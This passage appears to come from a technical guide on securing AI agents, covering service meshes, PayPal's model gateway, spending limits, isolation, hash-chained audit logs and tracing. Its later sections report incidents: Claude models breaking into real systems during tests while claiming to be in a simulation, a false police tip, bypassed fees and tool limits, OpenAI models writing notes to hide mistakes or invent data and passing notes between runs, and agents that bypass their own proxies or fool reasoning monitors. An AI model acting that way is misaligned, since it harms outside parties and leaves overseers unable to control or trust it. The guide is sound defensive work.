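A connection-level rule specifies which programs may connect to which, and a request-level rule also specifies which requests they may make. *MESHLIB* (Mostafaei and Van Liempd, 2026) gives the example of a login service that has to look up users in a second service. The second service also creates accounts through the same network port, so a connection-level rule can't let the login service look up users without also letting it create accounts.

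To tell requests apart, a proxy must parse each one. In Mostafaei and Van Liempd's test of the Cilium mesh, parsing roughly tripled both latency and processor use. The delay probably matters less for an agent than for an ordinary service, since a single model call can take seconds.

Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026) describes a two-week trial of agents in a service mesh. Red Hat engineer Roy Belio ran three agents, a coordinator, a worker and a critic, on Kagenti, the company's early-stage agent platform. Kagenti uses a form of Istio with one shared proxy per machine, which takes less memory than a sidecar for each program. The rules let the agents call one another and blocked outside callers. When Belio sent a request from an unauthorized part of the system, the proxy cut the connection before the agent received anything.

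All of this worked as it would for ordinary services. Belio also wrote a rule limiting the agents to two types of web request, but it had no effect because Kagenti's shared proxy works only at the connection level. Request-level rules would have required an additional proxy. Kagenti also had no way to track each agent's token use or cost.

The mesh could not make up for weaknesses inside an agent's own program either. One of the two agent frameworks in the trial had no built-in server, so Belio wrote 325 lines of code to connect it, while the whole agent took 40 lines with the other framework. The connecting code created security risks because it started a new process for every request and kept sessions in unprotected files.

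### PayPal's gateway for language models

A gateway can hold credentials and keep totals for a whole company, and these jobs would be awkward to spread across hundreds of sidecars. Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), who work at PayPal, describe in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* how the company uses a gateway this way for its calls to language models.

PayPal's gateway has to read a request's body to choose a destination, because the body contains the name of the model along with the prompt. An ordinary proxy can often use just the address and headers. The gateway therefore holds each request until the body has arrived, then passes it to a control service. This service identifies the caller, reads the model's name, checks that the caller may use that model, obtains a credential for the model's supplier, and checks the caller's spending and request rate. The gateway then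 translates the request into the supplier's format and sends it.

The answer comes back in pieces, sometimes thousands. Sending each piece to a separate control service would slow the answer down, so by default a small filter inside the proxy translates the pieces and counts the tokens.

Developers and applications receive only internal credentials, so a leaked configuration file doesn't expose a supplier's key. This also discourages people from bypassing the gateway, because a direct call to the supplier would fail without a key.

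### Spending limits

For each person, the gateway keeps a running total of spending on each model. Let $c(u,m,\omega)$ be what user $u$ has spent on model $m$ in the period $\omega$, such as the current month. A limit of $\theta$ dollars on a group of models $M_s$ gives the utilization

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\theta}\sum_{m \in M_s} c(u,m,\omega)$$

When $\rho$ reaches 1, a blocking rule stops further requests to models in that group. Suppose each employee may spend $100 a month on the largest models, and Maria has spent $70 on one and $30 on another. The gateway then blocks her requests to both but still lets her use cheaper models.

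Because the totals are separate for each model, an administrator can create a new limit on any group of models and apply it to the month so far. Such a limit could block people as soon as it takes effect, so PayPal first runs new limits in "shadow mode", where the gateway calculates and reports utilization without blocking anything. Users typically get a warning at 90% of a limit.

For agents, a limit per job may be more useful than a limit per person. PayPal's gateway does something similar with a signed budget that caps a workflow's total spending across all its users. The gateway's per-person limits cover only developers and people working through a platform. They don't cover an agent that runs as a business application under its own identity, which PayPal governs through the application's registration.

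The gateway adds a request's cost to the total only when the answer ends, so an agent with many requests in progress could exceed a limit before the total shows it. To prevent this, a gateway could reserve the maximum possible cost when each request starts and release the unused part afterwards.

Token spending is also a poor measure of harm. The refund agent could pay out thousands of dollars while spending a few dollars on model calls, so the payment service needs its own limit. If that service's proxy limits the agent to Maria's pace of 12 refunds an hour, the agent can issue at most $600 an hour at its limit of $50 per refund, instead of $90,000.

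### What happens when part of the gateway fails

For each component, PayPal decided in advance what should happen to a request if that component stops working:

| Failure | Result |
|---|---|
| The control service is unavailable | The gateway rejects the request |
| The access check produces an error | The gateway rejects the request |
| The check for sensitive data can't finish | The gateway doesn't send the request |
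| The spending check produces an error | The gateway rejects the request, or only logs the error in shadow mode |
| New rules fail to load | The gateway keeps the last working version |
| The metrics service is unavailable | The request continues as normal |

Access checks "fail closed" because otherwise anyone could escape the rules by waiting for an outage or causing one. Monitoring "fails open" because losing a graph of response times is no reason to stop a customer's phone call. Sasidharan and colleagues accept that when access checks fail closed, a broken control service stops all the traffic that depends on it.

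Monitoring and control are harder to separate with agents. If the shop's only protection against repeated bad refunds is a monitor that raises an alarm, that monitor serves as an access check, and the agent should stop when the monitor fails.

Failing closed also leaves an agent in the middle of a task. In March 2026 guidance, the industry foundation CNCF asks operators to decide what an agent should do when it can't reach the central access control system, and which systems the agent should still be able to use. An agent that gets an error may look for a way around it, so the safest choice for the refund agent is for the harness to pause the run without returning the error to the model.

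### Scale and overhead

As of September 2026, PayPal's gateway served more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses. It handled about 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models, and PayPal reports that the gateway is available 99.999% of the time.

In a benchmark, it added a median of 4 milliseconds per request, and no more than 11 milliseconds to 99% of requests. Two small servers handled more than 2,200 requests a second without a failure.

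PayPal measured these figures on its own system. The benchmark used a simulated model that always took 110 milliseconds, and it left out the work of processing the answer. All the simulated users shared one credential, so the gateway could take their identity from memory. Delays in production will depend on which checks are switched on, and the optional check for sensitive data could add much more delay. Even so, a delay of roughly this size is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for each model call.

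The evidence from PayPal's gateway covers calls to models, including those from coding agents. PayPal is still extending the gateway to tool calls and autonomous agents, so this evidence can't be used to judge how well a gateway controls what agents do. A separate PayPal platform governs which tools agents can reach.

The model gateway has some information about tools, because a model's answer contains its tool calls. PayPal uses this to find tools that a user keeps offering to the model but the model never calls, and recommends removing them to save tokens. The same data could help an administrator remove permissions an agent doesn't need.

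Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that a shared gateway concentrates risk. The gateway can obtain credentials for every supplier, so an attacker who took it over would gain far more than one who took over a single agent.

### What carries over, and what a proxy can't judge

Encryption, credential brokering, quotas and lists of allowed destinations work for agents with little change, because none of them depends on why a program made a request.

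A proxy can't tell whether a permitted request serves the user's purpose, so it doesn't solve the confused deputy problem. The payment service's sidecar could apply rules to a request's arguments, but it doesn't receive Maria's instruction or the ticket.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* similarly argues that connection rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service, but not from sharing too much private data with an approved one. For example, a restaurant-booking service may be approved, but it doesn't need a customer's medical history.

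The paper nonetheless argues that the network is the right place to enforce such limits. It draws on the end-to-end argument, the network design principle that a function belongs in the endpoints if only they can perform it completely. An agent open to manipulation can't reliably block its own leaks, so the paper concludes that something outside the agent must block them.

This argument treats the model and the harness as one endpoint, but a harness written in fixed code doesn't follow instructions planted in a ticket. It can also track where each value came from, which a network proxy usually can't. The harness is therefore the better place for rules about the source of data, while the network is better for limits on destinations and request rates, especially when the agent can tamper with its own harness.

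### Adding a model to the proxy

A model-based check can catch some of what fixed rules miss. For uses that involve sensitive data, PayPal's gateway combines fixed patterns with a detection model that considers the surrounding text, since the same number may be private only in some contexts. Depending on the settings, the gateway blocks the request, masks the data, or replaces it with realistic substitutes and restores the originals in the answer. Substitutes are useful when masking would interfere with the task. For example, a model can't apply an age rule to a masked date of birth.

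Sasidharan and colleagues describe this detection as probabilistic and say that it reduces exposure without guaranteeing that no private data gets out. Failing closed stops a request when the check can't finish, but if the check finishes and misses a card number, the request still goes through.

Even a small miss rate matters over many attempts. If a check misses each leak with probability $q$, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ leaks gets through is

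$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is about 63%. An attacker who can see which attempts fail may do better by changing the wording each time.

In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose an "agent mesh" that uses both types of check. A service mesh carries requests between services. Their mesh also interprets tool calls, messages between agents and points where a person must approve something. It can allow an action, block it, remove part of its content or send it to a person for review. They recommend fixed checks for permissions and resource limits, and "probabilistic enforcement", which uses models, for problems such as prompt injection and leaks. The checkpoints worked in 150 runs of a prototype, but a script approved every request for human review, so the runs did not test how well people or models would judge the actions.

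*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* proposes turning privacy norms into fixed checks on the sender, recipient, task and data labels, to avoid probabilistic enforcement. This moves some of the uncertainty rather than removing it, because free text must still be labelled correctly and the architecture sends cases that depend on context to a separate "semantic" engine, which uses models approved by an administrator.

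A reasonable design would apply the fixed rules first and limit the model to refusing requests the rules allow or referring them to a person. A mistake by the model could then block legitimate work or miss a bad request, but it could not give the agent access to a destination the rules forbid.

### Traffic that goes around the proxy

All of these checks depend on the traffic reaching the proxy, and Istio doesn't capture every kind of traffic. According to Istio's documentation, there is also little separation between a program and its own sidecar, so the program may be able to change the sidecar, shut it down or bypass it. Istio guarantees only that a program can't bypass *another* program's sidecar. If a refund agent disabled its own sidecar, the payment service's sidecar would still check the agent's requests to that service, but no sidecar would check its requests to a website outside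 the company.

Operators of ordinary services can often accept this risk, because a service written in fixed code doesn't normally try to avoid its proxy unless someone has broken into it. An agent with a command line writes and runs new code, which may open its own connections or install software that does, even if no one intends to evade the rules. The operator also has to limit which files the code can reach, because some actions, such as deleting files in the agent's own working folder, don't use the network and so never pass through a proxy.

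Google Cloud's *Best Practices for using Cloud Service Mesh egress gateways on GKE clusters* likewise advises against treating a mesh's routing as a security boundary. It recommends closing the other routes:

- The machines that run applications have no public internet addresses, and a firewall blocks their direct connections to outside hosts.
- Network policies let each application reach only the internal services it needs and an egress gateway, a shared proxy for outgoing traffic.
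- The egress gateway runs on separate machines, which are allowed to connect to the internet. It checks which application sent each request and where the request is going.

With this arrangement, code that bypasses its sidecar has no working route to the internet. Google Cloud allows an exception for direct connections to its own services, which have separate access controls. Each such exception is another route for the operator to check.

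If an application encrypts a request before sending it, the egress gateway can't apply rules based on the request's contents or the application's identity. Google Cloud recommends that applications send unencrypted requests to their sidecars, which then encrypt them. It is easy to set up a harness this way, but code that an agent writes will often encrypt its own connections. The operator can block these connections or accept that the gateway can't inspect them.

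### Isolation that was not in place

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

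*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the problem to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, Irregular, neither of which knew about the open connection. The earliest incident was in January 2026. On 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic began the review that uncovered the problem. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached only two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed the activity.

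The prompt had no effect on the network, and it made the models' situation more confusing. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September it revised this view, and it now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and were reckless in pursuing the task.

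Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns from earlier points. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and it repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of that case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

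In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is still far too often for an operator to rely on the model instead of a firewall.

Anthropic believes that working isolation would have prevented all four incidents, though it regards infrastructure as only one of several necessary layers. It also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Other new monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated the model's statements that its surroundings were simulated as true. A model-based check that reads the agent's explanations can therefore repeat the agent's mistake, whereas a firewall's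 rules don't depend on those explanations.

Testing the isolation would have been much simpler than judging the models' reasoning. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A small fixed program could try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, and the test would start only if the attempt failed. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so an alert on the first outside connection could have given someone hours to intervene.

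Correctly configured isolation can still fail if the isolation software has a flaw. In the incident that prompted Anthropic's review, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Other agents need internet access for their work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it then took unauthorized actions. If a task needs only a few outside sites, an egress gateway can block the rest. An agent that has to browse the open web can't be limited to a few sites, so its operator has to restrict what it can send and keep valuable credentials and private data out of its environment.

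## Audit logs and accountability

An agent that browses the open web can do things its operator did not foresee, and the operator then has to find out what it did. Engineers use an audit log for this, a protected record of who did what, when and under whose authority. It needs more protection than debugging logs because someone may have a reason to dispute or change it, such as a customer who denies receiving a refund or an employee who wants to hide one.

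The usual ways of protecting an audit log work for agents with little change. But an agent's log has to contain much more than a conventional system's, and even a complete log is weak evidence of why the model acted as it did.

### What an entry has to establish

An entry should let a stranger answer six questions without asking anyone who was involved. For the lamp refund, it might look like this:

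| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Actor | Payout sub-agent, run 8841, under its own workload identity |
| Authority | Maria, through the refund agent, with the token's number and her approval |
| Action | Issue a refund |
| Object | Order 5127, $40, to the card on record |
| Time | 3 March, 14:05:12 |
| Result | Accepted, with the payment service's confirmation number |

The authority field holds the delegation chain. If the entry names only Maria, she appears to have chosen a refund she may never have seen. With only the sub-agent's name, an investigator can't find the person whose request started the work.

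The audit log has to take the result of a refund from the payment service, because an agent can report a refund that it never made. The harness should also write one entry before it sends the request and another when the reply arrives. If the harness crashes in between, an engineer can see that the first entry has no match and check with the payment service. The log should also include refused calls, since a run of refusals is often the earliest sign of trouble.

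### How a hash chain exposes a later edit

A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character of the text changes the value, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same value. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

$$h(i) = H(\text{entry}(i),\, h(i-1))$$

Here $h(0)$ is a fixed starting value. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the log for the lamp might read:

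| $i$ | Entry | $h(i-1)$ | $h(i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up order 5127 | 0000 | a3f1 |
| 2 | Refunded $40 on order 5127 | a3f1 | 7c09 |
| 3 | Emailed the customer | 7c09 | e25b |

Suppose an employee has stolen $360 and changes entry 2 to $400 to hide the theft. An auditor who recomputes $h(2)$ gets d418 instead of 7c09. The employee could store d418 as the new $h(2)$, but then $h(3)$ no longer matches.

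The employee could also recompute $h(3)$, which would make the whole chain consistent again but change the final hash from e25b to 91ac. The auditor can detect this only with a copy of e25b from before the edit. The shop should therefore regularly send its latest hash to someone who can't change the log, such as an outside auditor. That copy also makes it possible to detect deletion of the newest entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

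A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged or an entry that was false from the start. If the harness pays a $400 refund but records $40, the chain preserves the wrong figure. To catch either problem, the shop needs a record that someone else keeps. It could compare its log with the payment provider's statement every day and investigate any refund that doesn't match.

The chain also doesn't prove who wrote an entry. If the writer signs the entry with a private key, it is hard for them to later deny having written it, a property called non-repudiation. A keyed hash doesn't provide this because, as with macaroons, anyone who can check one can also forge one. In an agent, the harness normally holds the signing key. A valid signature then shows that the harness sent the request, but not whether Maria wanted the refund or whether the ticket misled the model.

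### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

Operators of ordinary services send audit entries to a separate machine, under an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. This protects the log from an intruder who takes over the service. With agents, it also protects the log from the agent itself, since some agents have deleted evidence under pressure. An agent with a command line should have no access to the account that writes the log.

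*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) applies this rule to the harness. The harness writes every record, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The records go to a store that the agent can't modify. Shah and Kathrotia assume that nobody has compromised the harness and that the operator won't rewrite the store. The second assumption is a large one if the operator is under investigation, though sending hashes to an outside party partly addresses the problem.

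The design also does not prevent an attacker from steering the agent onto a channel that the harness doesn't log, or from flooding the harness with events.

### What an agent's log needs in addition

For a service written in fixed code, the six fields and the version of the program usually let an engineer work out why it issued a refund. An agent's behaviour depends on a long text that the harness assembled at that moment, so the log has to preserve the ingredients:

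- The exact model version and its settings. A general product name isn't enough if the provider can change the model behind it.
- The standing instructions and tool descriptions in force during the run. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of instruction files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness, so the log should also show which rules the harness enforced and which the model merely read.
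- The content that the agent retrieved, as it was at the time. A web page may have changed by the time anyone investigates.
- The arguments of each tool call, both as the model generated them and as the harness sent them.
- Each approval, with what the person saw and how many times the agent has used it.

Existing logs often lack the information needed to check whether an agent's action was approved first. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, researchers ran stored agent records through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program couldn't check whether an approval came before the action.

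The model's input also changes during a long run. When it grows too long, many harnesses have a model replace the older parts with a summary. In one set of tests, such summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. If Maria says "don't refund more than $40", the summary drops it, and the agent then refunds more, a log of tool calls will make it look as if the agent ignored her, even though the limit was no longer in the model's input.

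Shah and Kathrotia record each time an agent's harness moves information, such as when it reads a web page, shortens text, writes to long-term memory, hands work to a sub-agent or takes an action. Each record holds hashes of the input and output, labels for the information's source and trustworthiness, the current permissions, the checks that ran, and the previous record's hash. The harness has to attach the source labels itself because, in a study they cite, one planted line defeated a simple check that trusted source labels inside the tool's output.

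Shah and Kathrotia tested a working version of the design on 240 multi-step runs after inserting faults into them. Its records showed the original causes, as well as violations that didn't appear in logs of tool calls alone. The fixed checks added only microseconds, but others, such as checking whether a summary preserved a user's constraint, need another model call. Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults themselves, so the test doesn't show how well the design handles faults that nobody anticipated.

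### Privacy and storage

A log of everything the agent read also holds a lot of private data. The lamp ticket may contain a home address, and the customer may have pasted in a card number. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events so that people can trace and audit their operation. But the EU's data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, which is difficult when nobody can edit the log.

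One solution is to keep only hashes in the chain and store the text elsewhere, encrypted and with restricted access. The shop can then delete the text of a ticket and still verify the chain, but nobody can show what the agent read anymore. Ordinary hashes don't hide short data well, because someone can hash every possible phone number and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers, which prevent this as long as the key stays secret.

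Storage costs depend heavily on how the harness saves the text. The model receives the whole text again at every round, so saving each input in full stores the early parts over and over. If each of 40 rounds adds 2,000 tokens, the saved inputs come to

$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 40) = 1{,}640{,}000$$

tokens. Saving each new piece once, and recording which pieces made up each input, takes about 80,000 tokens plus a small index. Standing instructions that are the same for every ticket need only one copy.

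Deleting old text saves money and protects customers, but Shah and Kathrotia argue that if text from a run has entered an agent's long-term memory, the operator must keep the original for as long as that memory exists. Otherwise nobody can trace a bad memory back to its source.

### What was done, who authorized it, and why the model chose it

An investigator looking into a bad refund can usually establish what the agent did from the tool arguments and the payment service's confirmation. The token, the delegation chain and the approval show who authorized it, as long as they are specific. If Maria had approved "deal with the broken lamp" rather than "$40 to the original card", people could disagree about whether she authorized the refund.

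It is much harder to establish why the model chose the refund. Many models generate reasoning before they act, and the harness can log it where the provider makes it available. A hash chain can show that nobody has changed the text since, but the text may not describe what caused the refund. The model might write that the photo showed a broken lamp when the deciding factor was a sentence in the ticket that sounded like shop policy.

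Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by changing the input and checking whether the reasoning mentions the change. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. This shows that reasoning can read well yet omit something that changed the answer. The percentages are a poor guide to current agents, because both models are now old and exam questions are very different from tasks such as handling refunds.

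OpenAI's models sometimes write working summaries for their own later use. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, describes summaries containing instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour. OpenAI detected such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% while training GPT-6 Astra. In one case, an agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked.

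These percentages count detected plans to conceal something, so they don't measure how often stated reasoning is accurate. But they support keeping the intermediate text, because in these cases it revealed more than the answer the user would have received. An investigator can treat an admission in the reasoning as a strong lead, but should give much less weight to an innocent explanation. According to the Russian news report *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), Anthropic similarly holds that its models' explanations alone can't reliably establish their motives.

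A better test is to remove the suspicious sentence from the ticket and run the agent again, several times if its output varies. If the refunds stop, the sentence probably contributed to them, regardless of the agent's stated reasoning.

### Dividing responsibility with Audita

Du and Chen's Audita builds on this kind of rerun. It is meant for groups of agents and machines whose owners may blame one another after an accident. Every message between agents carries its author's signature, the hashes of the messages that prompted it, and the effect the author intended. A recorder seals each batch of messages under a single hash and links that hash to the previous batch.

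After something goes wrong, an operator states the bad outcome as a condition that software can check. Audita discards messages whose effects never contributed to it. It then looks for a minimal set $X$ of messages whose removal would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while holding another set $W$ as it actually was. Each message in $X$ gets a degree of responsibility

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

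Suppose the bad outcome is that the day's refunds exceeded $1,000. If two agents each paid $1,200, removing one payment would not have prevented the outcome. Both messages are in $X$, $W$ is empty, and each agent gets a degree of ½. If each agent paid $600, removing either payment would have prevented it, so each gets a degree of 1. These degrees add up to 2, so they can't be used as shares of a bill. Before reporting a cause, Audita reruns the events without it to check that the risk of the outcome falls.

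An agent can be responsible in this sense without being at fault. A malicious agent could wait for an innocent agent's message, cite it and then do something harmful, which would make the message a real cause of the harm. Under Audita, an agent is culpable only if it also broke a duty that someone had registered in advance. Du and Chen prove that, under their assumptions, an agent that follows its rules can't be found culpable. Forged messages don't change the verdict, and deleted ones make it less certain without clearing whoever deleted them.

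The proofs rest on three assumptions:

1. The operator can rerun the system exactly. This requires fixed model weights and a server that handles one replay at a time with no other traffic. With a model behind a provider's API, Audita can only repeat the run and report a statistical result.
2. Agents influence one another only through recorded messages. Real agents have broken this one. Mediafax reports that OpenAI models in training used an internal file-storage system to pass notes between runs that were supposed to be separate.
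3. Nobody steals a signing key.

Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems, where its error in assigning responsibility was about a third of that of a language model reading the log. They also built a benchmark of incidents based on public records of robot accidents. Audita recovered the responsibility they had built into the incidents and assigned none for genuine accidents. The language-model judges always assigned it to someone, which is useful to know for anyone accused by such a model. But the mathematics problems involved no customers or payments, and Du and Chen designed the incident benchmark themselves. To use Audita, the shop would also have to write down its agents' duties in advance.

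### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed a token or a fee to reach data, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

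In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages when it filled in a form on the department's site for unsolved murders. It claimed to have seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the page described no suspect and that Claude left the optional name and contact fields blank. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

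It is clear from the records what Claude did, but less clear whether anyone authorized it. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but left it free to submit forms. An audit based on registered duties, like Audita's, might find no breach unless someone had also registered a duty not to send false information. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that Claude seemed to be producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change this view.

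Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable. Both organizations had held a record the whole time. The police had the tip, without a sender's name, but found it in their files only after Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic had a transcript of what Claude did but hadn't found the relevant part. A hash chain would not have helped, because nobody had altered either record.

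The volume of logs makes auditing harder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins by its models. The agent overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while preparing files for the evaluator METR, and they included a break-in from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those.

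That search found no further cases as serious as the break-ins. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the police tip. The discovery doesn't contradict the result, because Anthropic considers the tip much less serious, but a search for the worst cases can miss smaller ones. OpenAI was quicker in two of the incidents that Mediafax covers, taking 10 and 22 days. A company that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would have lost the evidence of both the January break-in and the police tip before it started looking.

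Anthropic has since added automatic detection to its web tools. According to the Russian report, it blocked all the described cases in Anthropic's testing. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence that the detection would block new ones.

For the refund agent, the shop can write simpler alerts, such as for any refund to a card other than the one used for the order, or any form sent to an outside website. Detecting problems quickly matters because the agent keeps working until someone notices. At the payment service's limit of $600 an hour, an agent whose refunds were all wrong would pay out more than $1 million in 72 days.

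## Tracing and diagnosing failures

When an alert or a customer complaint reveals a bad refund, an engineer has to find the step in the agent's run that caused it. For ordinary services, engineers use distributed tracing, which records the path of a request through many programs. Traces are for debugging, so operators seldom protect them against tampering as they would an audit log, and often keep only a small sample of them.

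Tracing needs little change to record what an agent did and how long each step took. It is much less useful for finding the cause of a failure, because every step of a failed run can complete without an error.

### One refund as a trace

Most tracing tools follow the design of Google's Dapper, which Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010) described in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*.

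1. The first program to receive a request gives it a trace identifier.
2. Each program records a span for each piece of work, with a name, a start and end time, and an identifier. The span also holds the identifier of its parent, the span that started it.
3. When one program calls another, it sends along the trace identifier and the identifier of its current span. The second program uses these to label its own span.
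4. A central store collects all the spans with the same trace identifier and arranges them into a tree by following the parent links.

If the refund agent pays for the broken lamp directly, without the payout sub-agent, the trace might look like this:

| Span | Parent | Work | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Refund agent's whole run | 0.0–9.0 |
| 2 | 1 | Model call, which requests an order lookup | 0.1–2.0 |
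| 3 | 1 | Order lookup | 2.0–2.1 |
| 4 | 1 | Model call, which requests a refund | 2.1–4.3 |
| 5 | 1 | Refund tool call | 4.3–4.8 |
| 6 | 5 | Payment service issues the refund | 4.4–4.7 |
| 7 | 1 | Model call, which requests an email | 4.8–6.9 |
| 8 | 1 | Email tool call | 6.9–7.1 |
| 9 | 1 | Model call, which closes the ticket | 7.1–9.0 |

The model calls take 8.1 of the 9 seconds, so an engineer who wants a faster agent can ignore the payment service. Tracing is as useful for diagnosing delays like this in an agent as in any other program. But if the agent requests the wrong refund in span 4, the trace doesn't show why.

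### Standard fields for model and tool calls

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard names for the data in a span, so that one tool can read traces from many programs. Its older conventions cover web requests and database queries but, as Greptime (2026), a database company, points out, had nothing for running an agent. The newer ones for generative AI include these fields:

| Field | Value for the lamp refund |
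|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `chat` for a model call, `execute_tool` for a tool call, `invoke_agent` for the whole run |
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | `refund-agent` |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model that the harness asked for |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | The model that answered |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | The amount of text in and out |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `issue_refund` |
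| `error.type` | Empty unless the operation failed |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* both have the status "Development", so the names they define can still change. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, existing software keeps sending the older version of the fields unless an operator opts in to the latest one. Two agents in the same company may therefore use different names for the same thing.

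A bigger problem for diagnosis is that traces often omit the text of prompts and answers. Greptime notes that OpenTelemetry's library for OpenAI models records this text only if a developer turns the setting on. Otherwise, the trace shows that the model read 3,000 tokens and requested a refund, but not the text it read.

### Successful calls in a failed run

Suppose the customer has two orders, number 5127 for the lamp and number 5172 for a chair, and the model mixes up the digits. The agent refunds $40 on the chair instead of the lamp. The payment service finds a valid order with a price above $40, issues the refund and returns a success code. The trace marks every span as successful, and the shop's dashboard shows an error rate of zero.

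A success code means only that the service accepted and carried out the request. Ordinary programs can also send a valid request for the wrong thing, but many of their faults cause a crash or an exception close to the mistake. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts this with agents, which can fail silently and only later produce a wrong or unsafe result. To detect the wrong refund, the shop needs to check the values, for example that the order in the refund call matches the one in the ticket.

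Even when a span does fail, the cause may be many steps earlier. Suppose the shop has reduced the price of an order from $48 to $40 after a complaint. At step 3, the agent reads an old copy of the order that still shows $48. It then checks the warranty and writes to the warehouse. At step 18 it requests a $48 refund, and the payment service refuses because the refund exceeds the reduced price. The trace marks step 18 as the error, although the payment service worked correctly, and marks the lookup that caused the problem as successful.

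In an ordinary trace, the deepest failed span is usually a good place to start, because errors travel up from a broken service to its callers. Parent links record which program called which, but not which earlier result a later step used. In the lamp trace, all the model calls and tool calls have the same parent, and each model call receives all the text so far, so any earlier step could have influenced it.

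### Why a small sample loses rare failures

Recording every request can slow a busy service and fill its storage, so Dapper records only a sample. Google's first production version kept about one trace in 1,024. Sampling works when there are enough requests. If a search service handles 100 million requests a day and a fault affects one in 2,000, a sample of one in 1,000 still contains about 50 examples of the fault each day.

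If the refund agent handles 10,000 tickets a day and makes a certain mistake on one in 2,000, it has only 5 bad runs a day. The same sample of one run in 1,000 would catch one of them about every 200 days. The mistakes also vary, so a trace of one bad refund may do little to explain the next.

Many operators of ordinary services get around this by waiting until a request ends and then keeping every trace that contains an error or an unusual delay. The trace of the refund on the wrong order contains neither, so this rule would not save it. The shop may not learn that the run was bad until the customer complains a week later, after it has already decided whether to keep the trace.

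The shop can keep the full text of every run. Even if each run takes 80,000 tokens, 10,000 runs a day produce roughly 3 gigabytes of text, which is cheap to store, though keeping it all worsens the audit log's privacy problems. If the shop must sample, it should keep every run that moved money and sample the others.

### A taxonomy of failures

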